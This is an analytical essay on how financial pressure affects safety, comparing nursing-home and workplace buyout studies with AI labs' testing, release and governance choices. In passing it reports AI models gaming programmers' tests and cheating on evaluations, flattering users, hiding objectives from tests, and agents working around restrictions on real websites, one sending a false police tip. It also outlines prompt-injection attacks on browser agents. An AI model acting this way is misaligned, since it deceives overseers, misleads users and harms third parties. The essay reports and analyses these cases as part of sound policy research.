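Private equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them after three to seven years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,674 American nursing homes that such funds bought in 128 deals with other for-profit homes. It used records of 4.2 million short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the government health insurance programme for older people. About one in six of these patients died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

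A simple comparison of the same nursing homes before and after a private equity buyout gives 3 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. This figure is probably too low, because the homes admitted healthier patients after a buyout. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using how far patients lived from a nursing home owned by private equity. Distance affects which home patients choose, because most choose one nearby, but it has little to do with how ill they are.

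A simplified version of the calculation compares patients who lived relatively close to a private-equity home, 24 percent of whom went to one, with those who lived relatively far away, 4 percent of whom did. If the death rate were 0.4 percentage points higher among those who lived close, the extra 20 percent who went to private-equity homes would have to account for the whole difference, so their own risk of death would be 2 percentage points higher (0.4/0.2). The full analysis, which also allows for differences between homes, regions and patients, gives a similar result of 20 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, an increase of 11 percent. Gupta and colleagues calculate that this amounts to about 22,500 deaths over twelve years.

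The main weakness is that the result varies so much with the method. With the simple estimate, the same calculation would give only about 3,400 deaths. The larger figure depends on the assumption that living near one of these homes affects a patient's survival only by making the patient more likely to go there. The two groups are similar in age, sex and illness, which supports this assumption, but researchers can't test it fully.

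It is also hard to say how much of the harm comes from debt. After a buyout, interest payments more than tripled, and rent rose by 77 percent because funds often sold the buildings and left the homes to rent them back. Ratings and staffing fell more at homes that owed more before the deal, which suggests financial pressure was part of the cause. But the new owners also changed managers and strategy. Nursing assistants and other front-line carers spent about 3 percent less time with each patient, and earlier research implies this would cause roughly 2.5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, an eighth of the larger estimate. Either something else explains the rest, or the larger estimate is too high.

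### Buyouts that improved safety

In other industries, safety has often improved after private equity buyouts, even though buyouts usually leave companies with more debt. This suggests that debt does not always make companies careless. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) found a large and lasting fall in injuries after funds bought publicly listed companies, along with fewer violations of safety rules. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall in injuries at 11 to 15 percent.

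The likely explanation is that the stock market was no longer pressing these companies for short-term results. In an earlier version of the paper, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) linked the improvement to this weaker pressure, and found no such fall at companies that had already been private. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) found that safety in coal mines deteriorated under listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. The Pump Handle, a blog, reports research by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel in which companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts had injury rates 12 percent higher than others. Some of these companies may have been busy, which raises both profits and injuries. A company can therefore be under financial pressure even if it has little debt.

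Bernstein and Sheen (2014), in *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts*, used Florida health inspections from 2002 to 2012 and found that restaurants also became cleaner and safer after a buyout. The improvement was larger in restaurants the chain owned than in franchised ones under the same name, over which the new owners had little control, so the buyout itself probably caused it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), the fall in critical violations grew steadily over five years.

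Who pays and how readily customers switch probably explain much of the difference between restaurants and nursing homes. Diners pay their own bills and can easily go elsewhere. Nursing homes get about three-quarters of their revenue from the government, at rates that don't depend on quality, and earlier studies found that families respond weakly or not at all to poor official ratings. Owners may behave better where patients have more choice. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Ashvin Gandhi and others in which private equity owners provided more nursing time in competitive markets and less in concentrated ones.

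Inspection helps too, but mostly with what inspectors check. American regulators pay close attention to how many registered nurses a nursing home has. After buyouts, registered nurses' hours per patient rose by about 10 percent, while those of less qualified staff fell. Some of this may have been sound management, since registered nurses matter most for very sick patients. Bernstein and Sheen also used inspections to measure restaurant safety, so their result needs similar caution.

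Not every study of nursing homes found harm. Gupta and colleagues describe a study that used a similar distance method on five Ohio chains and found little evidence of worse care, though it covered long-stay residents and did not examine deaths. Two other studies found that homes owned by private equity did as well as other homes or better during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Which AI companies the findings fit

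The AI companies most like Rose's smaller airlines are labs that lose money and decide for themselves when a model is safe to release. OpenAI, which relies on investors to cover its losses, fits this description. The comparison would be weaker if investors kept offering it as much money as it wanted, because it could then make large losses without running short of cash.

Neoclouds are more like the indebted companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample, but they don't choose when to release a model. If they cut corners, the effects are more likely to be injuries on building sites, postponed repairs or weaker protection against hackers stealing a customer's model.

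Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta resemble the largest airlines, where profits made no clear difference to accidents. For these four companies, the studies of listed companies are more relevant than the studies of debt. A company with plenty of cash may still hurry a product to meet a forecast, particularly if its shares have just fallen. Anthropic has also faced this kind of pressure since its shares began trading.

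Nursing staff account for about half of a nursing home's operating costs, so cutting them saves a lot of money, but an AI lab would gain much less from dismissing safety researchers than from releasing a model sooner. Skipping a lockout procedure is therefore a closer parallel to cutting safety testing than reducing nursing staff is, although Cohn and Wardlaw counted injuries and did not measure how often companies skipped such procedures.

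Competition may also work differently in AI. It seems to have protected nursing-home patients, but in most models of AI races it makes disasters more likely. Both can be true because a nursing home competes for the same people whom bad care would hurt, while most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the lab's customers and could not take their business elsewhere. For everyday faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers, AI companies may behave more like restaurants.

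### Harms too rare to count

The effects in these studies are mostly between 5 and 15 percent, far smaller than in Gan's race model, where competition raises the chance of catastrophe from 6 to 75 percent. That is some reason to doubt that financial pressure makes companies reckless. But airlines, factories and nursing homes must meet minimum standards that inspectors enforce, which limits how far they can cut back on safety, so the effect could be larger where the rules are looser.

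Nobody could repeat Rose's study for AI disasters. She had 980 accidents to study, and there may never be even 50 of the worst AI accidents. With only 50, and everything else the same, her estimate would have been compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer accidents at the more profitable airlines to 32 percent more. The causes of AI accidents would also be harder to trace. Investigators can usually find out why a plane crashed and which airline was responsible, but if criminals used several AI models in a cyberattack, it might be impossible to tell which lab's missing test had contributed.

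Near misses would provide more data. Rose also studied incidents, which were almost 30 times as common as accidents and were defined as hazardous events that caused no serious injury or damage. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. The AI equivalent might be dangerous faults that users found after release but that a planned test would have caught.

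But companies decide what to report. At the largest airlines, reported incidents rose with profits, and Rose warns that careful airlines may report a higher share of their incidents. A lab that looked hard for faults and published them could likewise appear more dangerous than one that didn't look. Researchers would need to know how thoroughly each lab had searched before comparing fault counts.

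## What AI companies have built, released and held back

Financial pressure could make AI less safe by pushing companies to build riskier products or to release products before they finish testing them. The evidence on both comes from product launches, company documents and leaks.

### Coding tools

Anthropic's customers use its models for software engineering more than for anything else, according to inter.capital's investor page *Meet the father of Claude*. In February 2026, a year after releasing a trial version of its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic said the tool was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, out of $14 billion for the whole company. Coding suits a lab that needs revenue because programmers are expensive, so employers will pay a lot to save their time. The skill is also relatively easy to train because a computer can check whether code works.

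OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In March 2026 it announced that it was closing Sora, a video-making app that used a lot of scarce computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to concentrate on coding and business customers.

Coding matters for safety because labs use the same tools to build their next models. After a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) concludes that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic also told investors that its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research. Nolan (2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) quotes the company's warning that a misaligned model, one that doesn't behave as its developers intend, "could undermine that work". Labs would probably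 have tried to automate research even if coding tools had sold badly, but the revenue helps pay for it.

Customers have made coding models safer in one respect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes wrote code that passed a programmer's tests without solving the problem. Programmers complained, and in May Anthropic said its new models were 65 percent less likely to take such shortcuts. Tsoy's model covers everyday faults of this kind.

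### Agents that act for users

An AI agent carries out a task with many steps, such as booking a trip, by operating websites and programs itself. It can do more if it is logged in to the user's email and shopping accounts. Agents also give labs new ways to earn money. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began letting Americans buy goods inside ChatGPT and charging the seller a fee on each purchase.

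Giving an agent access to accounts also makes mistakes and attacks more damaging. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. It might then forward private messages to the attacker.

Anthropic and OpenAI handled prompt injection differently when they released agents that work in a web browser. Anthropic first released its agent to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. In its own tests, attacks had succeeded 23.6 percent of the time before it added protections and 11.2 percent afterwards. In October OpenAI released its Atlas browser to Mac users worldwide and offered the agent inside it to paying customers. OpenAI had added protections, such as making the agent pause on sensitive sites, but its head of security called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

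Competition did not force the two companies to move at the same speed, even though they faced the same rivals. But Anthropic was cautious only briefly. By December, after reporting far fewer successful attacks, it had opened the tool to all its paying subscribers. Agents remain hard to control, and the Bank of England wrote in November 2026 that recent incidents had shown this with both single agents and groups.

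### Flattery, engagement and advertising

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and published an unusually detailed explanation.

During training, a model's answers receive scores, and the model shifts towards answers that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new score reduced the influence of another score that had limited flattery. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before launch. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

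The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in the trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. It also reported that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. One of the company's goals was to increase daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This is good evidence that OpenAI cared about engagement. The link to revenue is less direct, because ChatGPT carried no advertising when the flattering update came out, though people who use a free product every day are more likely to start paying for it.

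Flattery by AI models probably has causes besides commercial pressure. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in summer 2025, Anthropic found some flattery in almost all of them, including its own. Training on human approval can produce flattery even if nobody is trying to raise daily use.

Advertising strengthens the incentive to make people use a chatbot more. If a billion non-paying users each saw ten adverts a week, and each view earned one cent, the company would take in $5.2 billion a year, and a change that increased use by 5 percent would add $260 million. Extra use by a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee earns nothing directly and uses more computing power.

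OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising a last resort in 2024. Only about one user in twenty was paying for ChatGPT in late 2025. The company promised that adverts would not influence answers and said it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Competition had delayed the adverts. In December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, Altman told staff to put advertising aside and improve the chatbot.

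In the same month as OpenAI's advert test, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot free of adverts, arguing that they would create an incentive to keep people talking. The promise cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses. In December 2025, Meta started using people's conversations with its AI to choose which adverts to show them.

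### Computing and staff for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never got close to that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, later estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety at OpenAI had left.

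These accounts come mostly from people who had fallen out with OpenAI, and the company moved some of the work to other teams. But a public promise with a number is easier to check than a general commitment, and OpenAI never published figures showing that it had kept this one. Even a lab that kept such a promise might devote little of its computing to safety. If its computing grew tenfold, 20 percent of the original amount would be 2 percent of the new total.

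The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. Most of the research money went on experiments and unreleased models. The estimate does not count safety spending separately, and doing so would be difficult because some work improves both the product and its safety, such as the work that stopped Claude from cheating on programmers' tests.

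### Shorter testing at OpenAI

The Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff squeezed the main safety tests for GPT-4o into one week before its launch in May 2024. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

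In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, down from several months. The report linked the change to competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

OpenAI assessed GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. A person who tested it said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Faster tests can be just as good, but tests lasting a few days could have missed those abilities unless the automated tools were much better at finding them.

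METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote that it had access to o3 for three weeks before OpenAI released the model that April. It described its evaluation as preliminary and relatively short, but still found the model cheating on some tasks.

Competition is therefore a documented motive for the 2024 launch date and a reported motive for the shorter tests in 2025. OpenAI was losing a lot of money in both years, but neither report links a test to a payment the company had to make.

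### Google's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies a major model. It published a short one three weeks later. Google and other companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to be open about how they tested their models. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking that promise. Google said it had tested the model and that the March version was experimental.

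The table gives the delays for several models released that year.

| Model | Company | Release date in 2025 | Delay before the safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | OpenAI | 2 February | 23 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April | No report |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April | None |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July | About six weeks |

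OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no report because it was not a frontier model. The differences between labs show that one could publish on time in the same competitive market. Google may have finished its tests and been slow to write them up, so the delay doesn't prove that it skipped any. No one has published evidence that money or a rival's launch caused the delay.

Better evidence about rivalry comes from Google two years earlier. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, away from the general public, partly because it made things up and could produce offensive answers. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up its reviews. Google faced a popular product from a rival but was not short of cash, as its parent company had just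 made a yearly profit of $60 billion.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

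A reasonable argument for such a clause is that once a rival has given everyone a model that can help build a weapon, a lab that holds back a similar model loses business and protects few people. But if several labs have the same clause, they could all lower their safety standards in response to one careless lab, each staying slightly safer than the last. The duty to announce any change makes this easier to notice.

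Anthropic reserved this right before OpenAI did. In 2024 it wrote into its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it might lower its safeguards if another company passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical commentary, objects that version 3.0 replaced this commitment with goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself. The criticism is largely fair, although according to TIME, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

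Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave competition as the reason, telling TIME that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its rivals went ahead. The commentary's title suggests another motive. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion to $380 billion between the two versions, so a pause would have cost its shareholders far more in 2026 than in 2023. However, no document supports this motive, and Kaplan's explanation would apply equally to a lab with no shareholders.

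On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" its new policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Rijo explains that this would trigger extra safety rules. If those rules are expensive, the company's response will be better evidence than the wording of either version of the policy.

### Investors' terms at OpenAI

OpenAI used to be a company with a limit on investors' returns, controlled by a non-profit. Investors wanted ordinary shares. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank, which would shrink to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured by the end of the year.

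OpenAI finished the conversion in October 2025. It removed the limit on returns but, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, dropped an earlier plan to end the non-profit's control. SoftBank then paid the rest of its investment.

This is a well-documented case of investors using money to change an AI company, because the amount and the deadline were public. The terms concerned ownership and did not require OpenAI to release any model by a particular date, and there is no public evidence that it shortened a test to meet them. The effect on safety would be slower and harder to trace. Investors' returns used to be capped, but shareholders now gain from every extra dollar of profit.

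### Models that companies held back

AI companies have also delayed or restricted models when doing so put them at some commercial disadvantage. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but did not release it publicly until March 2023, partly because it did not want to start a race. In the meantime, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and took a lead among consumers that Anthropic never overcame.

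In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone would be able to download. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time for safety tests because a model can't be recalled once people have copies. OpenAI released it in August. The delay probably cost OpenAI little revenue, since it was giving the model away. A lab might be less willing to delay a product that customers were waiting for.

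Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, including ones that attackers could use, and Anthropic wanted the companies that maintain important software to fix theirs first. A week later, OpenAI also limited a model built for security work to vetted users. Restraint can therefore spread between rivals, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests.

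Anthropic may have had motives besides safety for restricting Mythos. It was short of computing capacity and might have struggled to serve such a large model to everyone. It also charged high prices for the model after an initial allowance, and the announcement was excellent publicity. The security reason is still believable, because the model had found thousands of serious flaws that nobody had fixed.

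Anthropic accepted a clearer loss in its dispute with the Pentagon. Nolan reports that it refused to permit all lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a security risk. Within hours of Trump's announcement, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said its contract ruled out the same uses. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the security-risk designation in September. The dispute was about how customers may use a model, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would delay a new one.

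A company deserves no credit for a model's withdrawal when a government ordered it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary written that month, points out that an outsider could hardly tell this from a pause the company had chosen.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. One model had sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

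The suspension makes the tests less useful, because a test without the internet is a poorer guide to how an agent will behave online. Anthropic was also responding to failures that had already happened, and the police complained that it took two months to detect and report the false tip. The company was about to sell shares to the public, so it had reputational as well as safety reasons to act, and its announcement doesn't show how much each mattered.

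### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), says that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Shareholders therefore can't assume that the company will always choose the more profitable option.

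Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages on risk in Anthropic's disclosure to investors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also expects safety to become harder to measure, because its models have become better at hiding their objectives from some tests.

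Several of Anthropic's warnings describe financial pressures found in economists' models. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company said its success depends largely on having the best models. Some of its computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements. Anthropic also doubts that the entire insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI accident, so victims might never be fully compensated.

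Anthropic can also lose sales by enforcing its own rules. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement could affect its growth. At the third-quarter rate, the flagged customers pay roughly $850 million to $1.2 billion a quarter. The figure includes customers who broke commercial terms as well as those who broke usage policies, so not all of them are dangerous.

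*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a warning that the regulation Anthropic supports could affect "how and when" it releases models and slow its growth. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He expects Anthropic to slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

A prospectus is weak evidence that financial pressure has changed a decision. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves, because shareholders can sue if a company knowingly leaves out a serious one. Anthropic's prospectus is also written for investors, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it barely covers the risks to everyone else. Its warnings do show that Anthropic's managers and lawyers considered a conflict between safety and growth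 plausible enough to disclose. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy expert at Cornell University, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly.

### Why failures are easier to see than restraint

A flattering chatbot annoys millions of people, and anyone can notice a missing report, but outsiders usually hear nothing when a lab postpones a launch by two weeks to repeat a test. Suppose that in 100 releases, labs cut a test 20 times and delay a launch for extra testing another 20 times. If half of the cuts but only a tenth of the delays become public, outsiders will count ten cuts and two delays, and conclude that labs are five times as likely to be careless as careful.

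The bias can also run the other way. Cutting a test often causes no visible harm, and staff have had financial reasons to keep quiet about it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares if they criticised the company. Labs also choose which acts of restraint to announce, so the public hears more about the ones that earn good publicity. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out.

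Openness can make a careful company look worse, as with Rose's airlines. Anthropic told investors that regulators had used its disclosures to justify scrutinising it more closely than its less transparent rivals.

Individual cases can still settle some questions. Google's response to ChatGPT shows that a company with plenty of cash may accept more risk because of a rival. The limits on Claude Mythos Preview show that a lab may restrict its best model even under heavy pressure to earn revenue. None of the rushed releases took place during the credit squeeze of autumn 2026, so they can't show whether labs cut corners when borrowing gets harder. Leaks can't show how often labs cut tests, however many there are.

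## Rules that could protect safety decisions from financial pressure

Labs can rewrite their own safety frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so they are most likely to break a promise to test carefully when keeping it gets expensive. Other safeguards give people outside management a say in safety decisions. How well these work depends on whether those people can stop a release, what they know about the model and what they would lose by acting. The table shows the main safeguards of this kind as of December 2026.

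| Who | Power over a release | Information | Cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Can halt it | OpenAI's own safety reviews | The foundation's shares may lose value |
| Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can only choose directors | Notice of major company decisions | None to the trustees, who own no shares |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | None | Access inside the company | They may lose that access |
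| European Commission | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Documents, and the model itself on request | Europeans lose a product |
| California's attorney general | None, but can seek fines | Published frameworks and incident reports | The state may lose investment |

### Company structures

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public-benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Public-benefit status therefore protects directors who choose to be careful but does little to require care.

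OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release even when the company's own rules would allow it. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, directors must ignore shareholders' profits when they make safety and security decisions. But the foundation also received a stake of about 26 percent in the company, and that stake was then worth $130 billion. If halting a release had cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent, the foundation would have had $6.5 billion less for its charitable work.

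A dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 shows how hard such powers can be to use. The board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Employees had been about to sell shares at a high price, which gave them a financial reason to want him back, though many also trusted him. A board that halted a release could face the same threat, though this dispute was not about a particular release.

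Anthropic's trustees have no shares to protect, and they can elect a majority of the company's directors. They can't order a halt themselves, and new directors might arrive too late to prevent a release. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Trustees who often acted against shareholders could therefore lose their power.

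### Evaluators inside the labs

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows the company to redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

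METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That figure is commercially sensitive, and a company's own staff might have kept it private.

Anthropic compared METR's evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal powers but don't always use them in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had noticed serious problems but had not acted forcefully enough. METR's staff can only report what they find, and Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily.

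### Law in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act is the strongest of the laws in force. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by restricting a model, withdrawing it, or fining its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, its largest possible fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. A lab might accept the fine if a delay would cost more, so the power to withdraw a model matters more. But a developer could still use a withdrawn model outside Europe to build the next one.

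California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is roughly equal to five hours of capital costs for the $8.2 billion campus. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. The state's legislature had voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

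Congress has passed no equivalent law. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws or real enforcement by early December. The federal government can still act in an emergency, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models.

Courts could also make labs pay for harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep the existing liability rules and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability isn't enough on its own. This view fits Shavell's argument about companies too poor to compensate their victims.

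### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. Many of them probably own shares in the companies they want to slow, so the letter is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

The companies' leaders followed in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom and called for slower progress in capabilities. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant less growth (Berkowitz, 2026, in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

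Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law in November that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs, and would let the government block training or releases. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

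The wait is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can check the results. Suppose the next model takes 360 days of research without the newest model's help, and that help makes research k times as fast. After a wait of w days, the next model takes

w + (360 − w)/k

days in total.

| Speed-up from the newest model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 180 days | 187 days | 210 days | 225 days |
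| Ten times as fast | 36 days | 49 days | 90 days | 117 days |

A 90-day wait lengthens the schedule by 25% if AI doubles the speed of research, but more than triples it if AI makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest. The real delays would be shorter because researchers could still use older models. A lab might also try to avoid the wait by making many small upgrades.

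OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable AI can become relative to people. Labs would agree on a series of thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without these details, nobody outside a lab could use the limits to stop a release.

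### What a wait costs

At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the capital for a 200-megawatt campus costs about $1.8 billion a year if its chips last five years and investors require a 10 percent return. If the whole campus stood idle for 90 days, about $440 million of that would be wasted. If the chips last six years, the waste would be $390 million.

Amodei's wait need not leave any computing capacity idle. The lab could sell the new model from the first day and use the campus to run it for customers. Researchers could use the other machines for safety work or experiments with older models. The main drawback is that the next model would arrive later.

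Delaying a release costs more. Suppose a new model would have added 10 percent to Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion, and half of the increase would have been spent on computing. A delay of about 90 days would cost the company $850 million in profit, nearly twice the cost of the idle campus, even if older models kept every machine busy.

Delaying training is cheap only if the lab can use the reserved machines for something else. A remote campus may not suit inference, and a contract may not let the lab rent out its spare capacity. If the lab could use half of the $8.2 billion campus for other work, a 90-day delay would waste about $220 million.

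The contract also determines who bears the loss. If the lab has promised minimum payments, the lab does. If it pays only for what it uses, the data-centre owner does, and an owner with a lot of debt might not be able to absorb it. A borrower with Hyperion's debt service coverage ratio of 1.12 could lose only 39 days of income in a year before it could no longer cover its debt payments, though Meta's lease would protect Hyperion itself. Chipmakers would also lose sales if slower progress led labs to order less computing.

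Anthropic has tried some of these measures. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to security work. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The company said no security incident had prompted the delay.

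Anthropic chose to wait only 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, rather than the recommended 60 to 90. The Straits Times sees the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. These pressures are hard to separate, because a lab that waits alone gives rivals time to catch up, which would also worry its investors. Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress the day before Amodei announced the wait. If every lab had to wait, Anthropic would lose far less by waiting 90 days.

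Investors did not obviously punish the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, although AI shares in general were also recovering. The company had raised $93.5 billion less than two weeks earlier, so it could afford to wait, but a lab short of cash might not have delayed.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large labs can absorb fixed compliance costs that small companies can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a company that earned $100 million.

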